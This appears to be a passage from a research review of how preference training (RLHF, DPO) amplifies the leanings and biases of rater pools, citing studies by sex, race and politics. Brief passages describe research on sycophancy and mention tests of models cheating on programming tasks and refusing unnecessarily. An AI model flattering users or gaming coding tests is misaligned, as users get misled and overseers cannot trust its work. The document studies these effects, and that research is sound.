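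| Share of labels from group F | Raters choose milder (F at 50%) | Chatbot gives milder (F at 50%) | Raters choose milder (F at 20%) | Chatbot gives milder (F at 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 99.9% | 60% | 98% |
| 30% | 64% | 99.7% | 55% | 88% |
| 40% | 62% | 99.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% | 45% | 12% |
| 60% | 58% | 96.2% | 40% | 2% |

In the version where group F picks the milder answer half the time, raising its share of the labels from 20% to 50% lowers the pooled preference for that answer from 66% to 60%. If these people were judges who each decided their own cases, the share of mild outcomes would also fall by six points. The chatbot's share of mild answers falls by less than two points and stays above 98%.

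The effect on disparity is even larger. Suppose that when the employee is a man, both groups pick the milder answer half the time, and so does the trained chatbot. Among the judges, the gap between women and men would shrink from 16 points to 10. Changing the raters would shrink the chatbot's gap only from about 50 points to 48, because most of that gap would come from the training.

If group F picks the milder answer only 20% of the time, the pool's majority preference flips when group F supplies 40% of the labels. Raising its share from 30% to 50% reduces the raters' preference for the milder answer from 55% to 45%, but it reduces how often the chatbot gives that answer from 88% to 12%.

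In general, the majority answer switches when w equals (pM − 0.5) / (pM − pF). If both groups prefer the same answer, no mix of the two can reverse the majority, even if one group's preference is weak. Since women and men give similar labels in most tasks, changing the sex ratio of a pool would reverse the majority only on questions where opinion is already close to evenly split.

Courts that decide by majority vote also exaggerate their judges' leanings, but much less. If three judges each favour a mild outcome 60% of the time and vote independently, the panel reaches a mild outcome 65% of the time.

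A chatbot answers many kinds of question, and each kind has its own switching point. As the pool of raters changes, some answers may switch early, others late and many never. The average over all questions could then change fairly smoothly, even though someone who keeps asking the same question would see the answer change suddenly, if at all.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The example depends heavily on the penalty weight. If the weight were 1, the exponent would also be 1, and a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the milder one as often as raters chose it. Training would then average opinions as a court does. With a weight of 0.5, a 60% preference would become 69%. Ferrara and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 in all their main experiments.

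The result also depends on how often the chatbot gave the milder answer before training. If it did so 10% of the time, a 60% preference among raters would raise that to about 86%, compared with 98% from a 50% start. If it did so 1% of the time, the same preference would raise that only to 37%, so most users would still get the harsher answer even though most raters preferred the milder one.

The example also assumes that the reward model recovers the raters' pooled preference exactly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested this by comparing pairs of answers on which annotators agreed with pairs on which they disagreed. A reward model that had learned the true split would give the two answers closer scores when annotators disagreed. The reward models in the study produced similar score differences in both cases, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

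A reward model with that fault would push the chatbot even further towards the majority answer than the example suggests. Small changes in the pool of raters would then have less effect, except when raters are almost evenly split.

Majority voting before training, which the same paper describes as standard practice, has a similar effect. If five raters judge each pair and 60% of the pool prefers answer A, about 68% of the majority labels will favour A. The reward model is then trained on an exaggerated preference before the penalty weight has any effect.

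Real chatbots can also give far more than two possible answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that a reward model fitted to the preferences of a mixed pool of raters in effect ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives on average, so the majority's favourite can lose.

Suppose a third answer, C, recommends dismissal, and raters compare every pair equally often. Sixty per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer the informal warning, A, to either alternative. But the formal hearing, B, wins 70% of its comparisons because everyone prefers it to dismissal, while A wins only 60%. The reward model will therefore give B the highest score.

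In this example, the smaller group gets its first choice once it supplies more than a third of the labels. A minority can therefore have more influence than the two-answer example suggests, but it can also have less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can both dilute what a large group strongly prefers and smooth away a minority's rare but important preferences.

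*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general result. It studies sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and analyses when a bias in raters' choices makes a behaviour more common. According to the summary by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a behaviour becomes more common if the starting chatbot's answers that show it tend to get higher learned scores than its other answers, and less common if they tend to get lower ones.

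For the manager's question, mild answers therefore become more common if they score higher on average than the other answers the chatbot already tends to give. The raters might have preferred the mild answers because they were clearer or better written, without intending to reward mildness.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the trained model practically ignores the minority's preference. In its simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. Even a perfect reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, and training without a penalty produces a model that never gives the second.

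The analysis assumes that the language model can produce any mixture of answers and that training finds the best one. Real training satisfies neither assumption exactly. Still, the analysis shows that the problem would remain even if the reward model represented everyone's preferences perfectly, so collecting more or better labels alone would not solve it.

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the starting model. The penalty pulls the trained model back towards the starting one, so any skew in the starting model carries over. When they generated two answers to each of many prompts, the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so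 longer texts are usually far less likely.

Comparing the probabilities of two exact texts gives strong evidence about those texts but weaker evidence about kinds of answer. A chatbot can word an informal warning in thousands of ways, each very unlikely. Disparity depends on how often it gives any mild answer, which the comparison doesn't show.

In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues describe the mechanism in the worked example. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a perfect reward model, they find that a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. But they think the effect may be fairly small in practice, because real reward models are imperfect and a low penalty weight may correct their errors. If a reward model had learned differences only a tenth as large as the true ones, a weight of 0.1 would correct this. The findings in *Diverging Preferences* suggest that on contested questions,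 reward models often learn differences that are too large instead.

Xiao and colleagues also cite research in which language models often gave over 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion. This fits their theory, but other parts of training could have the same effect.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. In theory, the trained model then gives each answer as often as the reward model's preferences imply. Such a chatbot would respond to a change in its raters much as a court responds to a change in its judges. The researchers recommend this only for questions of opinion or taste, because a chatbot shouldn't give a wrong answer 10% of the time just because 10% of raters preferred it.

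The first version of the method often produced nonsense, including one reply that repeated "thank" over and over. After the researchers limited it to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, it reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% on one small language model and 41% on another, but the remaining mismatch was still substantial.

### Biases that raters share

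Ferrara and colleagues tested whether DPO absorbs a bias of known size. They took about 7,200 pairs of answers from a public dataset and signed most of them with invented names. Each first name suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a white person.

Sixty simulated annotators then chose between the answers, with four voting on each pair. A formula produced each vote from the answers' quality and the annotator's assigned bias. On average, the annotators favoured women's names and Black people's names.

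Some pairs contained the same answer twice, under two different names. When the names differed only in the sex they suggested, the annotators picked the one under the woman's name about 72% of the time. When signing an answer, the smaller of the two main language models gave women's names 50% of the probability before DPO and 96% after. In the larger model, the share rose from 47% to 97%.

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula for perfect training predicts over 99.9%. The trained models fell somewhat short of that, but the pool's bias was still much stronger in them than in the votes.

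The experiment on race resembles a pool with a dissenting minority. The annotators belonged to three classes of 20. When two copies of an answer differed only in the race suggested by the name, one class picked the Black person's name about 91% of the time, another 71% and the third 41%. The three classes together picked it 67% of the time. After DPO, both models gave Black people's names about 99% of the probability.

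One class of annotators, a third of the pool, leaned slightly towards white people's names, but the trained models showed almost no sign of this preference. Most of the other annotators leaned strongly the other way. At these voting rates, the first class would have to make up about 77% of the pool to change the majority, assuming the other two classes shared the rest equally.

The settings used to generate text can skew a model's output further. Before DPO, the smaller model gave Black people's names 52% of the probability, but it signed 79% of its answers with such a name when Ferrara and colleagues sampled with the usual settings. These settings favour the most likely words, which here concentrated the signatures on a few names.

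Ferrara and colleagues divide each annotator's bias into a part that all the annotators share and a personal deviation from it. The language model is trained without information about who cast each vote, so it can't reproduce one annotator's deviation. It can reproduce the shared part, because that appears in the votes as a general preference for certain names.

Raters' personal deviations cancel out as the pool grows, but training amplifies the lean that remains, so a larger pool is needed to bring the model's split close to even. Suppose raters have no shared preference between two kinds of name, and their personal leanings vary as much as they did within each simulated class. A pool of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, would lean one way by chance, typically by about 53% to 47%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, perfect training would turn this into roughly 75% to 25%. With 4,000 raters,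 the trained model's split would typically be about 53% to 47%.

Adding raters does not remove a bias they all share. A pool of 4,000 people who each pick the woman's name 72% of the time passes on the same preference as a pool of 40 who do the same. Changing who is in the pool helps only if the new raters pick the woman's name less often. If women and men have the same bias, a more balanced sex ratio makes no difference.

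Ferrara and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from votes alone how much of a shared preference is bias. If every rater favours a certain kind of answer, the labels look the same whether the raters are prejudiced or the answers are better. A name in a signature obviously shouldn't matter, but it is harder to say how mild an answer about a woman's misconduct should be.

In the researchers' own method, Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the developer names the trait that should not count. The method then estimates how much the annotators favour that trait and keeps most of this preference out of the language model. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO had caused. A single estimate for the whole pool worked almost as well as separate estimates for each of the 60 annotators, so the developer did not need to know who had cast which vote.

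An alternative method that gave more weight to whichever class of annotators the model fitted worst removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. Methods that protect the worst-served group, such as MaxMin-RLHF, would probably also do little about a bias that all groups share, because they are designed for disagreements between groups.

BA-DPO's users must specify which features are irrelevant. When Ferrara and colleagues named only the sex of the signature, the method removed 28% of the shift towards women's names and almost none of the shift towards Black people's names. The test was also easier than one with real labels would be, because the votes were generated from the formula that BA-DPO assumes.

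In another experiment, they corrected a model that DPO had biased. They retrained it on pairs of its own answers that differed only in the names, which brought the share of women's names from 96% back to about 50%. This required no annotators. Once a developer has decided what an outcome should be, it can therefore sometimes set that outcome directly, without changing who the raters are.

### The same test with real annotators

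Ferrara and colleagues had to simulate the raters because they knew of no public preference dataset that identifies its raters and also has answers marked by sex or race. Researchers have linked hundreds of thousands of criminal sentences to individual judges, but without such a dataset they can't link this kind of bias to individual raters.

Two other preferences could be tested on real people, using 30,847 choices by 227 annotators. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, the annotators picked the longer one 73% of the time. When only one answer used formatting such as headings or lists, they picked the formatted one about as often.

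DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by an average of 96 tokens (words or parts of words), or a third. Formatting became only slightly more common, and that change could be due to chance. Equally strong preferences had very different effects, which the simple formula does not predict. One possible reason is that the two answers differed markedly in length in 59% of the choices, while only 26% of the choices were between a formatted answer and an unformatted one.

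DPO made the model's internal scores favour formatted answers, even though its answers hardly changed. A model can thus acquire a preference that does not show in the answers researchers measure. Neither preference is clearly a bias, because a longer or better organised answer is sometimes more useful.

### Measured doses of gender bias

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of bias in the labels. They gave language models a description of a person and asked which of two jobs suited the person better. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

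A language model supplied the original preferences between the two recommendations, following the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The researchers then reversed preferences that went against gender stereotypes, with a probability of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

The experiment involved no people, but it can represent a change in a rater pool. Reversing 40% of the non-stereotypical preferences has the same effect on the labels as replacing 40% of the raters with people who always choose the stereotypical job. Between 52% and 58% of the original preferences matched the stereotype, depending on the language model. After the 40% reversal, the expected share is between 71% and 75%.

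The researchers trained five ordinary reward models on the altered preferences and used each to pick the better recommendation for each of 2,000 new prompts. They then trained language models on the chosen recommendations. As the bias in the preferences increased, a substantially larger share of the trained language models' job recommendations were stereotypical. The pattern was similar in all three families of language model tested.

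This procedure has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward model picks the higher-scoring recommendation, however small the difference. But the people in the descriptions differ, and a bias changes the recommendation only when it outweighs everything else that affects the score. A larger dose can therefore change the recommendation in more cases, which would produce a gradual rise overall even though each case changes all at once.

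Training on the biased job preferences also affected the language models' film recommendations, although films were not part of the biased training. The models more often recommended the film that people of the named person's sex tend to rate more highly. The worked example above treats each question separately, but real models generalise, so raters' choices on one subject can affect answers on another.

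Gaebler and colleagues compared the ordinary reward models with one that adds up scores for 89 behaviours, most of them unrelated to gender. One item measures whether a model treats people differently because of their demographic traits, but not which group benefits. This reward model can penalise discrimination, but it can't directly learn that raters prefer women in some jobs and men in others. With it, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little as the dose rose.

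Its design is a plausible reason, but its training data also differed. The ordinary reward models trained on 400 job preferences, all subject to the reversals. The behaviour-based model trained on 200 of these and on unaltered rankings from tests on other subjects, which may have diluted the bias.

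## Does a model change when different groups supply its labels?

Gaebler and colleagues altered the labels by computer, so their experiment shows how a biased pool could affect a model, but not how real groups of people would. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same language models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings gave slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Other researchers have found that a model's answers also come to reflect the opinions of whichever group supplies its labels. But none of these studies measured whether a model treated women and men more equally, which a parallel with Schanzenbach's finding would require.

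### How women and men rated the answers

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, including 549 women and 510 men. The researchers collected questions about gender from bias tests and sets of provocative prompts, and had a language model without safety training answer them. For some answers, they told the model to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Some answers were crude. When asked why Australian women were aggressive and stupid, the model accepted the premise and gave reasons.

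Each participant rated five of the 1,761 answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, and about three people rated each answer.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of agreeing that an answer was toxic (odds ratio 0.82, adjusted for country, age, politics and ethnicity). The paper reports this as men rating the answers 18% less toxic, but the figure compares odds, not scores. If women agreed that an answer was toxic 40% of the time, men would agree about 35% of the time. Men were also less likely to see stereotyping (odds ratio 0.79). The sexes did not clearly differ on the other three qualities.

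In most of the rating studies above, women and men gave nearly the same labels. The exception may be due to that study's subject, since groups seem to differ most over material that concerns them.

Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of calling an answer emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues turned the ratings into preference pairs, in which the better-rated answer was preferred, and used DPO to train a model on them. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They repeated the training on seven open models, all versions without the usual safeguards. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Two human experts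 checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time.

Averaged over the seven models, the versions trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's (p = 0.002, which implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.06 to −0.01). GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness as present or absent. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

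A group's overall generosity or strictness disappears when ratings become choices between two answers. It therefore can't explain why the group that rated emotional awareness more generously produced models with less of it, or why the women's models were less toxic. Women and men must have ranked some answers differently, whether because of their sex or because of the particular people who took part.

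The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity and emotional awareness. If it happens to rate responses more as liberal or White raters would, models trained on those groups' ratings will score higher even if other people would not find them more emotionally aware.

The differences between rater groups did not clearly extend to the quality they had not rated. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings were about equally emotionally aware (p = 0.86), and models trained on different political and ethnic groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not clearly differ in toxicity. When Ali and colleagues used everyone's ratings, though, training on toxicity alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, and training on emotional awareness alone lowered toxicity by about 0.15. So the effect of who did the rating was either confined to the quality they rated or too small to detect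 in the other.

People within each group often disagreed. Agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the other groups, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. "Women's ratings" are therefore an average over women with quite different views, and another sample of women might have produced a different model.

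Repeating the training on seven models does not solve this problem, because all seven used labels from the same women and men. The small p-value is evidence that the difference would recur in other models, but not that it would recur with other raters. Researchers could check this by dividing the participants at random rather than by sex and seeing how often the two halves produce models that differ by as much as 0.035. Orlikowski and colleagues ran a similar check when they predicted people's labels, and shuffled groups gave predictions as good as those from the real groups. The ethnic comparison is even less reliable, because only 138 participants were Black.

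The experiment also compared single-sex pools. If the effect is proportional to the share of women, raising that share from 30% to 50% would lower the toxicity score by only 0.007.

### Who rates and how their ratings are combined

In the same study, keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. The models' scores fell by 0.242 when the researchers kept every rating and by 0.158 when they used majority votes. The difference between those reductions, 0.084, can be compared with the 0.035 difference between the women's and men's models. The 53% is not comparable to the 18% difference between women's and men's ratings, because the 18% refers to the odds that a person calls an answer toxic.

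| Change in training | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |

On this common scale, the method of combining ratings mattered about 2.4 times as much as the raters' sex, and the choice of rating scale mattered slightly more than sex did.

Ali and colleagues argue that majority voting does worse because it suppresses minority views. Their other results make this explanation less convincing. When they picked one person's rating of each answer at random, which preserves minority views about as often as they occur, toxicity fell by 0.146, no more than with majority voting. Both methods reduce 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761, so the loss of information may matter more than whose views are lost. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer,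 but it lowered toxicity by 0.229, perhaps because an average partly reflects how strongly people felt.

### Judgements about equal treatment

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied views on equal treatment by showing 1,000 crowd workers in the United States pairs of online comments, often offensive, that were alike except for the group they mentioned. One pair differed only in whether Scandinavians elect female or male leaders. The researchers favoured pairs on which earlier workers had disagreed. The workers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other, then guessed what the average American would say.

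Women and men gave almost identical answers. Men's odds of accepting unequal treatment were 1.01 times women's. Other traits mattered more for people's own views:

| Group | Compared with | Odds of accepting unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 times |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 times |
| High-school education | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 times |

The paper's figures imply that older people were less willing than younger people to accept unequal treatment, although its discussion of age gives the opposite direction. Race and LGBTQ+ identity had clear effects only on the guesses about the average American.

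The result on sex matters most for the comparison with judges. These labels are about whether a system should treat groups alike, and replacing men with women in the pool would hardly have changed them.

Lerner and colleagues next trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, to predict each group's labels. To get enough data, they added an older dataset that mostly recorded guesses about the average American's views. The classifiers therefore learned what people in each group thought others believed, which may differ from what those people believed themselves.

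Training on a group's labels did not reliably help a classifier predict that group's labels. On a measure where guessing scores 50, the classifier trained on women's labels scored 62.0 on women's labels, and the one trained on men's scored 62.7. On men's labels, the women's classifier scored 60.7 and the men's 59.8. Each classifier did slightly better than the other on the opposite sex's labels, though the gaps are small enough to be noise. The classifier trained on White annotators' labels did better than the one trained on non-White annotators' labels on both groups' labels, possibly because it had more data.

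The researchers also combined the separate classifiers by vote, with equal weight for each group's classifier. This ensemble predicted labels significantly better than a single classifier trained on everyone for 9 of 24 combinations of sex, race, age and party, and significantly worse for none. It helped some very small groups, including one with five annotators, and the largest group of women. Combining classifiers often cancels out their errors, whatever data they learned from, so an ensemble trained on randomly formed groups might have done as well.

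Dividing people by one trait at a time may also miss real differences. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that combinations of traits contributed substantially to explaining people's labels.

### Training on different groups' opinions

Several studies from 2026 trained models on different groups' opinions, though none repeated Ali and colleagues' experiment with new raters. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used American women's and men's answers to opinion surveys. For each question, they paired a reply arguing for the group's most common answer with one arguing for a different answer. They trained four models on these pairs with DPO and tested them on 265 new questions.

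Models trained on women's labels and models trained on men's labels both came closer to their own group's answers, but the women's models improved 6.3 percentage points more (interval 2.5 to 9.9). Before training, the models had matched men's answers better than women's. Afterwards, the women's models matched women better than the men's models matched men. The same number of labels can therefore improve a model's match with one group more than with another.

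The method exaggerates the difference between the sexes. Zhao and colleagues trained only on the 450 questions where women's and men's most common answers differed, and every training pair favoured the most common answer even if many people had chosen another. They also trained each model only once per group. They suggest comparing the results with models trained on randomly formed groups. Ali and colleagues' results need the same check.

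This training also affected the models' responses outside the survey topics. When people described a personal conflict in which they were in the wrong, training on Republicans' answers made all four models affirm them less, and training on Democrats' answers made three of the four affirm them more. Ali and colleagues may have found no such spillover between groups because they looked at only two qualities.

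Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, varied the composition of the pool more directly by simulating one pool that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican and another with the proportions reversed. Each simulated person preferred whichever available answer was most popular in their party's survey responses. They trained pairs of identical models, one on each pool's preferences, five times for each of three model families.

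On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the paired models chose different answers 12% of the time in one family, 21% in another and 41% in the third. In every run, the model from the mostly Democratic pool gave answers more popular among Democrats. With gentler training, the figure for the most responsive family fell from 41% to 3%.

Two models can also diverge by chance, even if they learn from identical pools, and the main experiment did not include such a pair for comparison. In a smaller experiment that came close to this comparison, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each pool's labels with labels from the whole population, and the two models disagreed on a steadily smaller share of questions.

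| Share of labels from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

In the last row, both models learned from the same mix of people, so the remaining 3.8% difference shows roughly how much models differ by chance. The experiment was run only once, on one small model. Still, the gradual decline fits the earlier prediction that a model's average behaviour can change smoothly with the pool.

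In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices between chatbot answers that also records the raters' backgrounds. They trained one model on the choices of all 1,394 raters and another on those of a panel of 145, drawn by lot to match the US population on seven traits, including sex, age, ethnicity and religion. A language model then judged which model's answers better fitted 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write. The panel's model won 62% of the comparisons.

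Representativeness may not be the main reason for the panel's large benefit. When the researchers kept all the raters and weighted them towards the same population targets, the model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time. They proved that this weighted training has the same objective as training on the panel has on average. The 145 people selected may, by chance, have produced a better model than another such panel would. The panel's model also saw each of its training pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool, but repetition is a less likely explanation because Sana and colleagues found the same ranking after they shortened the panel's training. Their main comparison did not include a panel of 145 chosen without regard to background.

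Having equal numbers of annotators from each group does not guarantee that a model's judgements will be equally close to every group's. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' judgements of online comments with those of annotators from a demographically balanced dataset. When the researchers built the models' profiles from other datasets, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

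### Lower toxicity and smaller disparity

A model's toxicity score resembles the average severity of a court's sentences, while Schanzenbach's finding was about the gap between men's and women's sentences.

In the invented example below, switching from men's labels to women's always lowers average toxicity by 0.035, the effect that Ali and colleagues found.

| Labels used in training | Toxicity of answers about women | Toxicity of answers about men | Average | Gap |
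|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| Women's, if all answers improve equally | 0.265 | 0.165 | 0.215 | 0.100 |
| Women's, if answers about men improve more | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.215 | 0.130 |
| Women's, if only answers about women improve | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.030 |

The average is not enough to tell the last three rows apart. Ali and colleagues' result resembles the overall difference in severity between female and male judges, and that difference is not enough to calculate d, the interaction coefficient in the judge studies.

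The other outcomes don't measure disparity either. A model could answer survey questions as a typical woman would and still advise women to ask for lower salaries than men. It could also fit a set of principles written by the public better on the whole while treating women and men less equally. Lerner and colleagues' labels concern equal treatment, and a developer could use their classifiers to make a moderation system more even-handed. But Lerner and colleagues tested only how well the classifiers predicted people's judgements, not how a system built with them would treat people.

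### An experiment to match the judge studies

An experiment that parallels the judge studies would have to vary the raters' sex and measure how differently the models trained on their labels treat women and men. Researchers could recruit 500 women and 500 men and randomly divide each group into ten pools of 50.

The raters would choose between answers to questions about particular people, such as how a manager should discipline an employee or what salary an applicant should request. For each rater and question, researchers would randomly give the person a woman's name or a man's. This corresponds to assigning cases to judges at random. Each rater would see only one version of a question, which would make the purpose of the experiment harder to guess.

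The researchers would train a copy of the same model on each pool's choices, using the same number of labels, instructions and aggregation rule. They would then ask each model new questions in matched pairs that differ only in the name. The outcome should be something that can be measured without a second model to score it, such as a salary in dollars or the length of a suspension in days. A consistent gap within the pairs would be evidence of bias. A separate set of questions, in which women's and men's circumstances differ as they do in real life, would measure disparity.

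The analysis would treat each pool like an individual judge. Suppose the outcome is the percentage of answers that recommend a mild punishment, and the gap between women and men typically varies by 3 percentage points among models trained on different pools of the same sex. With ten pools of each sex, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points in this gap between the women's pools and the men's. With only one pool of each sex, as in Ali and colleagues' study, researchers can't separate the effect of the raters' sex from the effect of the particular people who joined.

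Adding pools with 25%, 50% and 75% women would show whether the gap changes gradually or suddenly. Because each question appears with both kinds of name, the researchers could also calculate the gap in the raters' own choices and see how much training enlarged it. They should report outcomes for women and men separately, because worse outcomes for one group can close a gap.

This would require new labels, because Ferrara and colleagues knew of no public preference dataset that both identifies its raters and marks the answers by sex. Researchers could start with the ratings that Ali and colleagues have already published. They could split the 549 women and 510 men at random into five pools each, retrain one of the seven models on each pool's ratings, and test the retrained models by swapping names in a task like the job recommendations that Gaebler and colleagues used. Because the ratings concern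 toxicity, finding no change in the gap would be only weak evidence about other kinds of label. A clear change would be direct evidence that the sex of the raters can affect how a model treats women and men.

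## What shapes a model's biases besides who the raters are?

By the time raters compare a chatbot's answers, developers have already trained it on vast amounts of text and usually on examples of good answers. If those stages determine most of a model's biases, changing the raters will make little difference to them. The raters' instructions and working conditions may also matter more than their sex or race, and some preference labels don't come from people.

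### The same labels on different starting models

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to score answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's biases remain after this training. They examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

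One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". More generally, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

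Published reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from one Llama model and one Gemma model, using identical labels and settings. With about 77,000 preference labels, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. More labels narrowed it further, and closing most of it took about 100,000 or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 labels. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed markedly even after more than 630,000 labels, though that developer used a method designed to preserve more of the starting model.

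These numbers are large compared with those in most experiments on raters. Ali and colleagues, for example, had fewer than 30,000 ratings, so their starting models probably strongly influenced the results. But the women's and men's versions had the same starting models, so those models can't explain the difference in toxicity between the versions.

The starting model can affect a chatbot in two ways. The penalty in preference training pulls the chatbot back towards the model it started from, as Xiao and colleagues emphasised, and the reward model inherits leanings from the language model it was built on.

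Christian and colleagues trace the difference to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their training experiment can't show this alone, because it began with models that had already been trained beyond that stage. But with only pretraining, Llama also gave relatively more probability to achievement words, and Gemma to relationship words. A bigger limitation for this report is that the study measured one-word answers about values and did not test how a model treats women and men.

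Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 biases in reasoning and judgement, such as giving a different answer when the same risk is described in terms of survival instead of death. They took two pretrained models and trained separate copies of each on two collections of example answers. The resulting models had more similar biases if they shared a starting model than if they shared examples, but both similarities were weak. On a measure of grouping that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by starting model scored 0.10 and grouping them by examples scored 0.03.

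### Are models closer to some groups because of pretraining?

*The Ghost Annotator* suggests that pretraining brings models' judgements closer to those of some groups than others. The models usually matched the judgements of young men from sub-Saharan Africa least, even though these men were the largest group in the dataset, with 169 annotators. The researchers conclude that adding annotators from a neglected group would not be enough alone.

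The data can't support that conclusion. These annotators' labels were used only to measure the models, not to train them, so the number of young African men in the dataset could not have influenced the models. The experiment also tested only models that had finished all their training, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages. Testing each model's pretrained version as well would help distinguish them.

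Chance may explain the difference between groups. For each group, the researchers calculated the share of members who were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. If groups didn't matter, this share would be about 25% in every group. It was about 22% for the young African men and 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, the group most similar to the model. That is a gap of about 7 percentage points, but with ten groups of about 150 people each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 11 points between the highest and lowest shares.

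The researchers consider the result robust because it hardly changed when they profiled different models using different datasets. However, they compared every profile with the same annotators, so a chance pattern among those people would have appeared each time. When they built the profiles from the annotators' own dataset, the closest and furthest groups changed from model to model.

### The examples and answers that developers choose

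Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers, had the most influence on the opinions their models expressed. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one of two public collections of examples and asked them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion.

In one collection, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. After a Llama model was trained on it, the probability that the model gave a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. In the other collection, 67% of the relevant examples supported the policy or cause they discussed, and the same model moved towards support when trained on it.

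Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with two widely used preference datasets, and most of the further changes were smaller than those from supervised fine-tuning. They describe these changes as minimal, which is a little too strong, because the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 with one training method and 0.27 with another.

They attribute this to the pairs of answers. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mainly in style or length. When they created pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO changed the models' opinions much more, especially if a model already leaned towards the preferred side.

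Changing the raters could therefore have little effect even when the old and new raters disagree. Suppose women and men have different views on how a manager should discipline a female employee. If both of the chatbot's answers recommend a formal hearing, the raters can only pick the better-written one. Their views on discipline will affect the model only if the developer shows them answers that recommend different treatment.

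Supervised fine-tuning also seems to matter a great deal in some recent commercial models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind researchers gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only this one further stage of training. The resulting models performed very similarly to the released ones on tests of unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other companies' models, and they did not test for bias between groups of people.

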